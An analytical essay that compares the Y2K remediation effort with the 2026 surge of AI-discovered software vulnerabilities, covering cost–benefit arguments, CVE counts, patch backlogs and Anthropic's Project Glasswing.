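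The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also judged the effort justified and the spending necessary, because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that inaction could have dire consequences. This judgement reflects how the risk looked at the time and doesn't measure the harm averted. The committee had also spent almost two years urging organisations to act. Newsday quotes similar testimony from Koskinen, who said he knew of nobody working on Y2K who doubted that they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure. These people had seen more faults than anyone else, but they also had the strongest reasons to believe that their work had mattered.

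Other writers argued from professional duty. Evan and Manion (2002), in *Minding the Machines*, a book on preventing technological disasters, called Y2K an "ironic failure of information technology", treating it as a real failure rather than a false alarm. An article in Communications of the ACM argued that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics obliged members to fix and disclose Y2K faults, because it told them to minimise threats to health and safety and to report signs of danger. This argument is strong where the people at risk could not protect themselves, like the pregnant women in Sheffield, but it gives little reason to spend heavily on a program whose failure would inconvenience only its owner.

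### Why did countries that did less have so little trouble?

The differences between countries had puzzled Anderson well before the rollover. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds, while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. The two groups used similar equipment, so he thought they could not both be right. After the rollover, the Senate committee suggested four reasons why the forecasts for other countries had been too gloomy. It did not test any of them, though each could in principle be checked against evidence.

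One suggestion was that outsiders had poor information about how ready other countries were. Spending figures from International Data Corporation, which the Cooperation Center published and Thomas reproduced, allow a rough check. In 1999 the United States spent $34 billion on Y2K, Italy $2.5 billion and Venezuela $100 million. The Center had no good count of computers, so it divided spending by the number of telephone lines, which gave about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela.

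By this measure, Italy was making half the American effort in 1999. That overstates Italy's overall effort, because International Data Corporation put total American spending at $134 billion, only about a quarter of it in 1999, and Italy had probably done less in earlier years. Telephones are also a poor proxy for computers. Quiggin's best example therefore seems to be a country that started late and did less, not one that left its systems alone.

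Concern about Y2K also extended beyond English-speaking countries, contrary to Quiggin's claim. The Senate committee noted that some analysts estimated that Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States. Dutch doctors told Anderson that their hospitals were testing equipment much earlier and more thoroughly than British hospitals. A proper comparison would therefore have to rank countries by the Y2K work they did, because language is a poor guide to it.

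The committee also suggested that late starters had made many cheap repairs in the last two months of 1999, using what the leaders had learned. Some evidence supports the claim that repairs became cheaper. According to Thomas, people in 1996 expected to pay $1 to $2 to repair a line of business code, and more than $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce, but automated tools improved so much that the cost fell to a few pennies. If that means five cents, a late starter could repair at least 20 times as much code per dollar as an organisation that paid the 1996 price. Young recalled in *Reflection on Y2K* that even companies that started late usually beat the deadline.

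Late starters may also have received repairs without asking for them. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software makers issued patches worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. This works well for a standard product with many users but doesn't fix a program that a bank wrote for itself, although the bank could still use the cheaper tools.

Quiggin contradicted the committee on timing in *The Y2K scare* (2004), an earlier version of his paper. He wrote that the Eastern European countries from which Western governments had planned to evacuate diplomats made little or no additional effort in the second half of 1999. Neither he nor the committee gave spending or repair records to support their claims. Monthly invoices from software suppliers, or records of who installed which patch, could settle the matter for particular countries.

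Quiggin had two further objections to the idea that some countries copied others. He argued that if engineers really had to check vast numbers of individual devices, the Italians could not have avoided this work by borrowing American results. This is partly right for devices that differed from site to site. But by the end of 1999 forecasters expected far fewer chips to fail than they had a year earlier, so skipping those checks was less risky than it had seemed. He also asked why Australia should not have waited, as Italy had, for others to do the expensive work. This is a good question for Australia, which spent A$12 billion by official estimates. It applies less well to the United States, because if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or test results to copy.

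The committee also credited the influence of multinational companies. A comparison of firms within one country could test this explanation. If local firms with no foreign owners or customers had as little trouble as the multinationals' suppliers, the multinationals' influence cannot be the explanation.

Finally, the committee thought that organisations had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty so they could deal with problems quickly. Work logs from power stations and hospitals would show how often this happened. The Kazakh power station that ran one process by hand after 1 January is a documented case. But this explanation gives Quiggin considerable support, since staff who wait for a fault and then work around it are fixing on failure. He did not discuss the limit of this approach, which is that a team of engineers can take over one process by hand, or perhaps five, but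 not every process in the country at once.

Quiggin has long complained about the lack of evaluation. Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin said that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits of the alternatives. Backus and colleagues (2001) did look back in *Comparing expectations to actual events*, which compared a forecast they had made for a technology company in mid-1998 with what happened. Such a comparison can show whether a forecast was good, but not how much damage the repairs prevented.

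### How little quiet proves

People who worked on Y2K often complain that successful prevention looks unnecessary because it leaves no visible disaster, a problem now called the preparedness paradox. Zachary Loeb, a historian at Purdue University who studies Y2K, told NPR in 2024 that if people do what a crisis requires, others will often remember the crisis as a joke. According to TIME, relief in the first days of January 2000 soon gave way to derision. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

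The paradox explains why people might undervalue a successful effort, but it cannot show that an effort succeeded, because no disaster follows needless prevention either. To learn anything from the absence of disaster in January 2000, we have to compare how likely it would have been if the threat had been serious with how likely it would have been if the threat had been trivial.

An example with invented numbers shows why a lack of serious disruption in a well-prepared country is weak evidence that the threat was trivial. Suppose that any country would have a 99% chance of escaping serious disruption if the threat was trivial, and that a well-prepared country would still have a 95% chance if the threat was serious, because its repairs would probably work. Escaping disruption would then be only 1.04 times as likely in that country under a trivial threat as under a serious one (99 divided by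 95). Someone who began with a 50% belief in each would end with a 51% belief that the threat was trivial.

An unprepared country's outcome is more informative than a prepared one's. If an unprepared country had only a 50% chance of escaping harm from a serious threat, its escape would favour the hypothesis that the threat was trivial by about 2 to 1. If cheap late repairs raised that chance to 80%, the ratio would fall to 1.24 to 1.

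| Invented case | Chance of quiet if the threat was serious | Chance of quiet if it was trivial | Quiet favours "trivial" by | A 50% belief in "trivial" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared country | 95% | 99% | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| Unprepared country | 50% | 99% | 1.98 to 1 | 66% |
| Unprepared country with late repairs | 80% | 99% | 1.24 to 1 | 55% |

Quiggin could answer that many countries were unprepared. If ten of them had been independent trials, the ratios would multiply. Quiet in all ten would then favour "trivial" by more than 900 to 1 without late repairs, and by about 8 to 1 with them. But the countries were not independent, because they bought similar equipment from the same makers and received the same patches. If their outcomes were all bound to be the same, ten quiet countries are no stronger evidence than one. The strength of the comparison therefore depends mainly on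 how many repairs the late starters made and how much they had in common, and neither side measured these.

Many official reports left out faults that news services had covered, and according to another article in Communications of the ACM, computers fail so often that nobody could really tell which faults came from Y2K. The record can therefore support the claim that there was no serious disruption abroad, but not that there were no faults. The first claim is easier to reconcile with a serious threat, so the quiet abroad is weaker evidence against such a threat than it first seems.

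In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. In an article that Purdue University summarises, Loeb compared the outages with experts' warnings that Y2K, a mundane glitch, would disrupt air travel, banking and other services at once. The outages show that a shared fault could do this in 2024, but they are weaker evidence about 1999. Thomas himself concluded that systems at that time depended on each other less closely than people had feared, while supply chains have since become much more tightly connected.

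### The total and the last $60 billion

A government could have bought only part of the Y2K work, but people on both sides tend to judge the spending as all or nothing. A programme can be worth its total cost even if a large part of it was wasted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Y2K disaster would have cost $2 trillion, and that spending $100 billion made it 10 percentage points less likely. The expected benefit is 10% of $2 trillion, or $200 billion, which is twice the cost, so the programme as a whole would have been worth having.

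Now suppose that the first $40 billion went to the most critical systems and provided 8 of the 10 points of reduction. Its expected benefit was $160 billion, four times its cost. The remaining $60 billion reduced the probability by only 2 points, for an expected benefit of $40 billion, which is $20 billion less than it cost. The government would have done better to stop at $40 billion. The last $60 billion would have had to reduce the probability by 3 points to break even.

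Under these assumptions, the faults Thomas found are consistent with the lack of trouble in the countries Quiggin points to. Serious faults in critical systems are evidence about whether the first $40 billion averted harm, while small firms that did nothing and had no trouble are evidence about the last $60 billion. Quiggin's recommendation, to repair critical systems and wait for the others to fail, means stopping the spending early.

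The real numbers are unknown, but some evidence suggests that the later spending bought less. In 1998 Anderson noticed that his local water company was spending about £30 million on Y2K, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that. Yet by June 1999 the water regulator's assessors rated the whole industry free of material risk. Unless the northern company greatly increased its spending before then, most of the £30 million probably bought little extra readiness. Anderson did not name the companies or compare their systems in detail, so part of the difference may have been justified.

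Some spending had almost nothing to do with the fault. One Cambridge department asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room. Thomas, who defends the effort, says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. He also accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services, although he thinks some exaggeration was needed to get people's attention.

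Not every inspection that found nothing was wasted, because nobody could tell beforehand which ones those would be. CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* quotes a practitioner who recalled that about 70% of the concern had proved unfounded, "but you had to do the research anyway". His figure is only a recollection, but his point also applies to Kraft, which could not have found its three faulty controllers without testing the others. The argument is much weaker for systems whose owners could have tolerated a failure, since they did not need to know about the fault in advance.

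### What people knew in 1998

A fair judgement of the managers and officials who chose to repair widely has to use the evidence they had then, because a decision can be sound even if it later turns out to have been unnecessary. Anderson gave an unusually clear forecast at a seminar in July 1998. He gave a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system. He gave a 15% chance of lesser disruption in parts of the country, 60% of indirect damage from business failures overseas, and 20% of no measurable damage to the economy. He considered his view fairly typical of engineers working on Y2K.

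Anderson meant the 5% only as a rough order of magnitude. But in the invented example, even a 5% chance of losing $2 trillion has an expected cost of $100 billion, as much as the whole programme. He was also estimating the risk in a country where companies were already making repairs, and it would presumably have been higher if they had all stopped. Given these odds, a large effort in 1998 was reasonable.

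By December 1999 Anderson had become much less worried, mainly because of what the university had found. In 1996 he had bought a secluded country house with a well, partly because he feared Y2K unrest, but the well had since broken and he was not sure he would bother to fix it. He also noted that his warnings in 1997 and 1998 had received massive press coverage, while journalists found his later reassurance boring. Managers who followed the news would therefore have heard more about why they should start spending on Y2K than about when they could stop.

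Quiggin says the evidence for fixing on failure was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year. He does not claim that the answer was obvious in 1998. His main argument uses Gartner's forecast that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, which left about twice as many for later. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, he reasoned that the best estimate for 2000 was twice zero, or zero.

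This is a good argument against expecting hundreds of critical failures, but not against expecting a few. If failures occurred independently at random and one was expected in 1999, the probability of seeing none would be 37%. Gartner's shares would then imply about two in 2000. Organisations had also repaired many systems by 1999, so the lack of failures was partly a result of the work Quiggin was judging. A device that reads only the current date could not show its fault until 1 January 2000.

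Some officials had doubts before the rollover too, so Quiggin's scepticism was not just hindsight. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. It reasoned that firms knew exactly when the problem would arrive and could arrange other ways to keep producing. It was also puzzled that others had rated Germany and Japan as high risks. However, the Treasury's argument assumed that firms would use the time to prepare.

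Phillimore and Davison (2002) wrote in *A precautionary tale* that the most common defence of the spending afterwards was that it was worth it "just to be on the safe side". They saw Y2K as an example of the precautionary principle, which recommends acting against a possible danger before scientists are fully certain of it. They found it odd that the companies and governments behind the Y2K effort routinely opposed applying this principle to global warming. A later critic complained, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, that people had stopped asking how probable a harm was and asked only whether it was possible.

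That criticism applies to some of the spending, but not to Anderson, who stated his odds and changed them when he had better evidence. Precaution also doesn't require an organisation to remove every risk. Quiggin thought that, even under the precautionary principle, organisations should have considered how bad each failure could be, repaired the critical systems and monitored the rest.

The decision to begin a broad programme in 1998 looks sound on this evidence. By mid-1999, an organisation that had tested its critical systems could reasonably have left many non-critical ones alone. The large federal agencies instead finished work on nearly all of theirs, and their patchy cost records make it hard to say how much they would have saved by waiting.

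## Where does the comparison with AI hacking hold, and where does it fail?

Quiggin's advice to let most systems fail and then fix them made some sense for date faults, because nobody was trying to use those faults to do harm. Date faults occurred on a predictable day, however important the system was, while a vulnerability does no damage until an attacker uses it, and the attacker can choose the target and the time. In October 1999, GAO made the same distinction between Y2K, which it classed as a problem caused by the computer systems themselves, and attacks by people with malicious intentions.

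### An opponent who can choose

At the last count before 2000, eight of the federal government's critical systems were still not Y2K compliant. If their dates had failed, the government would have lost those eight and perhaps some others that depended on them. Eight systems with an open vulnerability are more dangerous, because an attacker can search for them and may use one to get into others. Repairing a high percentage of systems is therefore less reassuring against hackers than it was against date failures.

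Fixing on failure also works badly against an opponent. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects attackers who hold a rare flaw either to use it sparingly to avoid notice, or to use it widely before a patch exists. In the first case the owner, like the laboratory in Sheffield, doesn't know there is a failure to fix. In the second, many owners need help at once.

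Unlike date faults, attackers also change their methods. Justin Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, recalls how thieves stole card data from one large American retailer after another. He credits chip cards and encryption, rather than better monitoring, with ending this, because they made the stolen data less useful. By his account, criminals then moved on to whatever still made money.

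But attacks take effort, which helps defenders. Elze, who works for a security firm, argues that most flaws never matter in practice because an attacker cannot reach them or has an easier way in, such as a stolen password. An owner can therefore protect a faulty program by cutting it off from the internet, which would not have prevented a Y2K failure. But repairs also achieve less than they did for Y2K, because an attacker can still use a stolen password after an organisation has patched every flaw, whereas correcting every date removed the whole Y2K hazard.

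### Repairs that reveal the fault

A hospital that published its repair for a scanner's date fault helped other hospitals and endangered nobody. A security patch also gives attackers information about the flaw it removes, so anyone who has not installed it is in more danger than before. Even a hint can be enough to find a flaw, as in October, when one team found one in PHP after hearing only that something was coming. Large organisations often delay installing updates because they have to test whether anything they depend on will break. Hendrix and Faler report that hurried patching may have caused several outages in November. The open sharing that helped late starters in 1999 would now help attackers too, unless the makers and main users of the software get the information first.

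How much AI has worsened this depends on whether it has become better at finding flaws or at exploiting them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, but they had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

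Epoch AI found much less certain evidence of progress in finding flaws. The number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw. The model more clearly improved on earlier tools by raising fewer false alarms and rating the severity of flaws more accurately, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

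A jump in AI's ability to exploit flaws matters most for flaws that are already public, because an attacker who has seen the patch does not need to find the flaw. It also makes the old, unrepaired flaws that Lindner described as a "pile" more dangerous than they were in 2025, even if AI never finds a new one.

### A date that moves

Officials in the 1990s could count back from 1 January 2000 and set a deadline for each phase of the work. The corresponding date for AI hacking is the day attackers get the capability that defenders already have, and nobody can calculate when that will be.

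Estimates of how fast AI's hacking abilities are improving have risen quickly. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though this might have been a one-time jump.

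The head start in finding flaws may already be over. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, in code that Niels Provos wrote in 1998. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) reports that he has since found the flaw again with three other models. One of these was open-weight, which means that anyone with enough computing power can run it without the maker's supervision. Finding a flaw that he knew was there is an easier test than finding a new one. But he also reports that the open-weight model made discoveries in a widely used code library without his steering it, and he estimates that such an audit costs tens to low hundreds of dollars. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer believe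 anyone can restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

Without a fixed date like Y2K's, a manager who wants to postpone the work can always do so, and no official can say when a delay has become too long. A government or a large customer could set a deadline, but people might take it less seriously than one set by the calendar. One advantage of having no date is that there is no single moment when every remaining fault takes effect, so a repair made a month late still protects its owner from then on, provided that no attacker has already exploited the fault.

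### Many faults that nobody has seen

Y2K crews missed some faults, as Social Security found when it checked a second time, but they knew what they were looking for and could write a test for it.

There is no equivalent of the Y2K date test for vulnerabilities in general. Provos had checked his own code before he added it to OpenBSD, but neither he nor any other reviewer saw the flaw. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Greg Otto, 2026), Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, said he was not sure how a human could have found a flaw that AI had found in the core of Linux. A clean result means only that today's model found nothing, which is useful to know but does not certify the program the way a successful date test did.

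### Does the work end?

A simple way to compare Y2K repair with hardening software against AI hacking is to treat each as a backlog of faults. The backlog shrinks each month by the number of faults fixed minus the number newly found. Dividing the number of known faults by that difference gives the months needed to clear it. Y2K resembled a backlog of 10,000 faults with 500 fixed a month and no new ones found, which takes 20 months to clear. If people find 400 new faults a month, the same backlog takes 100 months. If they find 600, it grows by 100 a month and is never cleared.

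| Found each month | Fixed each month | Time to clear 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 20 months |
| 400 | 500 | 100 months |
| 400 | 600 | 50 months |
| 600 | 500 | Never |
| 600 at first, then 3% fewer each month | 500 | 52 months |

When the two rates are close, a small improvement has a large effect. In the third row, people fix 20% more than in the second and finish in half the time.

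The last row shows why it matters whether the supply of flaws is finite. Suppose 20,000 flaws are still hidden and searchers find 3% of the remaining ones each month. They find 600 in the first month, as in the hopeless case, but after about six months they are finding fewer than 500 a month, and the repairers eventually catch up. If new code and better AI models add another 500 findable flaws a month, the repairers never catch up, and the backlog settles at about 13,300.

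Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes that the supply of vulnerabilities is finite. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the browser's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said defenders could "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no flaw among the 271 that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that AI was finding familiar kinds of errors rather than new ones.

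Stamos thinks each new generation of models could find hundreds more flaws in the same basic software. Mozilla's results partly support this. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and the next search of much the same code found twelve times as many. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but the first result was clearly a poor guide to how many flaws were left.

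Duplicate reports can also help estimate how many flaws there are. Suppose two people search separately and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the second person found half of the first person's flaws. If that person also found about half of all flaws, there are about 200 in total. If only five are the same, the estimate rises to 2,000. In May, Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" in AI reports about Linux (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). This suggests that the tools could find only a limited number of flaws. But people who use similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the method underestimates how many harder ones remain for a better model.

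### What the counts for 2026 show

Far more vulnerabilities have been published in 2026 than specialists expected even after Mythos Preview appeared. In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) projected 65,632 for the year, already 50% above a February forecast. The year's count in CVE, the public catalogue, passed 100,000 on 13 November. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) total about 106,000 through November, compared with about 47,800 in all of 2025.

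| Month of 2026 | Gamblin's forecast | Published | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 673 |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 928 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 1,313 |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 1,814 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 1,557 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 1,609 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 1,439 |

Most of the growth up to April came from two organisations that were cataloguing more flaws, some of them known for years, and Gamblin calculated that AI accounted for less than 1% of the total. His forecast assumed that this extra cataloguing would continue, so it cannot explain why November's figure was three times what he expected. The most likely reason for the excess is increased use of AI to search for flaws.

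The extra flaws are not all trivial. By Epoch AI's figures, about half of those published up to November were rated high or critical, compared with 41% in 2025. These ratings measure how much harm a flaw could do, not whether anyone will use it. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security firm Tenable, told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was making "larger haystacks" without finding more needles.

Microsoft's monthly releases show how fast patching work reaches customers. Its July release fixed a record 622 flaws, according to Hendrix and Faler. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621, called the right way to count "anyone's guess", and noted that some of the flaws were in online services where customers had nothing to install. The August release fixed fewer flaws. In September, Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch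 Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026).

That August lull is a reason to be cautious about signs of a peak. In November, Torvalds relayed news that developers of BPF, one part of the Linux kernel, now fix bugs faster than people report them. He thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that the tide "may" be starting to turn, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). Some reporters took his remarks to mean that the surge in patches had peaked, which is a stronger claim than he made. In terms of the model, BPF has moved from the fourth row of the first table to the second or third.

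The catalogue also grew by only 1% in November, after 14% in October and 22% in September. The number of critical flaws has stayed below its August peak. The easier flaws may be running out, or the people who check each flaw before it enters the catalogue may have reached their limit. The number of entries without a severity rating rose from 866 in October to 1,493 in November, which would fit with overloaded staff, and some of those entries could be critical flaws.

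The catalogue and the simple model both combine two backlogs, the flaws that software makers have yet to fix and the patches that their customers have yet to install. When Microsoft fixes 1,000 flaws, its own backlog shrinks, but each of its customers has new patches to install. Software makers could therefore be catching up while their customers fall further behind. In the 1990s, the same organisation often wrote and installed the fixes, as the Social Security Administration did for its own software.

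### What carries over

Companies depend on shared components at least as much as they did in 1999. In November, researchers found a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of the 500 largest American companies use, according to a New York Times report that Hendrix and Faler cite. As with embedded chips, most of these companies did not make the faulty part and need someone else to repair it.

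Y2K and AI hacking also share the problem of missing inventories, and even a good list of products may not show what is affected. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of software flaws, a speaker from Red Hat explained that suppliers use inconsistent names for the same component, and that catalogue entries often lack the details needed to match a flaw with the products that contain it. A hospital may therefore know every product it owns and still be unable to tell whether a new flaw affects it. Hospitals had the same trouble with embedded chips in 1998.

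Old systems are still hard to repair, as they were for Y2K crews who had no source code. Today a product's maker may have stopped supporting it, and devices such as cameras or industrial controls often have no security team responsible for their software. Some of this software cannot be patched at all. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who blames decades in which the industry put quick release ahead of secure design. An official from the US cybersecurity agency told the forum that AI tools were also finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it can be unclear who should record them.

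In *Anthropic Mythos*, Steve Blank expects many systems run by organisations with few staff, such as county water utilities, regional hospitals, school districts and small electricity cooperatives, to remain unpatched for years. Most small firms that did little about Y2K suffered little harm, because their faults were mild and easy to notice. Small organisations today should not expect the same. Attackers used to need skilled people for each target, which protected organisations that were not worth the effort, but automation removes much of that protection.

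The long tail now includes some of the people who write the software, because many shared components depend on a few maintainers with little money. These maintainers receive long AI-written bug reports, some of them false or duplicated. Speakers at the forum wanted the companies that use this software to send tested patches as well as reports. In 1998, nobody had to send a bank patches for its payroll program, because the bank owned the program.

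### AI also speeds repair

The automated tools that made Y2K repairs much cheaper came late and dealt with only one kind of fault. AI can propose a repair for almost any kind of flaw as soon as somebody finds it. A speaker from the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed all of them. He added that engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it.

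Other evidence is less favourable. A speaker from Broadcom warned that AI can identify a real flaw and still recommend a weak repair. In April, Schneier was not confident that AI would patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because fixing a flaw requires understanding and testing the whole system. Capital One releases new versions of its software frequently, so it deploys fixes quickly, but a factory that can stop its machines only twice a year gains little from a patch that took minutes to write.

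AI therefore raises both the repair rate and the discovery rate in the model, and the time needed to clear the backlog depends on the gap between them. If an organisation doubles its repairs from 500 to 1,000 a month while discoveries double from 400 to 800, it clears its backlog in 50 months instead of 100. If repairs rise only to 700 while discoveries double, it never clears the backlog.

### Who gains from AI in the end?

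Most people in the dispute expect a bad period first, and they disagree mainly about what comes afterwards. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, told Otto in March that the next year or two would be "a perfect storm for offense", since one attacker can create work for millions of defenders. He now runs a company that sells AI security, so he benefits if customers believe him. In November Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reportedly expected a wave of vulnerabilities within months and too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

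AI may favour defenders because repairs last. Once the maker has fixed a flaw and users have updated, attackers can't use it again and have to find a new one. Developers can also search their code before they release it, so new software should start with fewer flaws. They can share the cost of a search among everyone who uses the result. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that AI favours defenders, as long as they can make patches and get them to users quickly.

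Stamos gives the strongest reason to doubt this. Much basic software is written in older programming languages that do little to prevent memory-handling errors, and he thinks all of it may be insecure against a sufficiently capable AI. If so, patching would never be enough, and developers would have to rebuild the software, which he says nobody is doing. Blank argues that attacks will keep growing exponentially, with no stable state for defenders to return to. He writes that a response that is adequate now would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two.

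Blank's figures assume that capabilities double every four months. The second figure would be about 34 with the AI Security Institute's February estimate of 4.7 months, and eight with its earlier estimate of eight months. Blank also compares growing attacks with a response that stays the same, although defenders can use each new model too. He hopes that AI-driven defence will eventually create a new balance.

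Provos disagrees with both camps. He assumes that attackers and defenders have equal AI, concludes that defenders can't win by patching faster, and wants organisations to install controls that make a flaw much less useful to whoever finds it. He estimates that three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the public breaches he analysed. Elze's history of card theft supports this approach, since retailers gained more from changing what thieves could steal than from trying to keep up with them.

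Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine existing arguments for each side and concluded that AI would not favour either across the board. The list includes both the claim that attackers need only one success and the claim that they must get through every defence. Both can be true, because an attacker with a thousand possible victims needs only one of them to be weak, while a particular victim with several layers of protection is safe if any one layer holds.

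Lohn wrote a year before Mythos Preview, but his refusal to give a single answer fits the evidence since then. Firefox is close to the best case for defence because it has one vendor, a skilled security team and users who mostly receive updates automatically. Even if Holley is right about Firefox, that tells us little about a water utility whose control software has had no vendor for ten years.

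## Who is coordinating the defence against AI hacking?

Unlike Firefox, most software passes through several organisations before it reaches users, and someone has to get them to act in the right order. In the late 1990s the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion did this for the United States. In 2026 AI companies run the most prominent programmes, because they own the models that find the flaws. Governments mostly give advice and collect information.

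### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about a dozen large technology companies. By 22 May, its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In October it merged Glasswing with another access programme and created three access tiers, as reporter Drew Todd wrote in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

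After the expansion, Glasswing had about 200 partners, not many fewer than the 250 organisations that worked with the Y2K Council. But the Council's partners included national trade associations, which could pass information to all their members. A Glasswing partner mainly gets a better tool for searching the code it is responsible for.

Anthropic offered its partners $100 million of free use to search for flaws, but finding them is no longer the hardest part. The company wrote in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what AI had found. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promised to move its support steadily towards fixing flaws and getting patched software into use. Congress's emergency Y2K fund was more than 30 times the size of Anthropic's offer, and agencies could spend it on repairs.

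Anthropic cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, and few repairs have been confirmed. Most of the public figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the situation in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts the findings in Anthropic's ledger, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's latest figures.

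| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Patched | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 disclosed to 281 open-source projects | 97 | 6% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 9 November | 37,966 findings in the ledger | 217 | 0.6% | VulnCheck |
| 30 November | 5,087 in 680 open-source projects | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

The first and last rows are the easiest to compare, although one counts flaws that Anthropic had disclosed and the other counts flaws it had identified. The share patched doubled between them, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because Anthropic was finding flaws faster than maintainers could repair them.

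The ledger looks much worse, partly because it covers far more findings. Only 7,349 of these findings were public by 9 November. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. Slow record-keeping must explain some of this, since three weeks later Anthropic reported almost three times as many patches as the ledger showed.

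The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gave a much larger figure in October, reporting that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. This presumably includes flaws in the partners' own products, which partners can fix without telling the public, so outsiders cannot calculate what share they have fixed. Bruce Schneier had already complained about this lack of detail in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security. He found it suspicious that so few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

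Maintainers are the main reason for the delay. Anthropic wrote in May that several had told it they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to disclose flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches, according to a report on longform.social. By that month, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws. Anthropic has done far better with its own systems, where it says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Those issues may have been easier or less serious, but the company could also order the people responsible to fix them, which it can't do elsewhere. The Social Security Administration had the same advantage with its own code in the 1990s.

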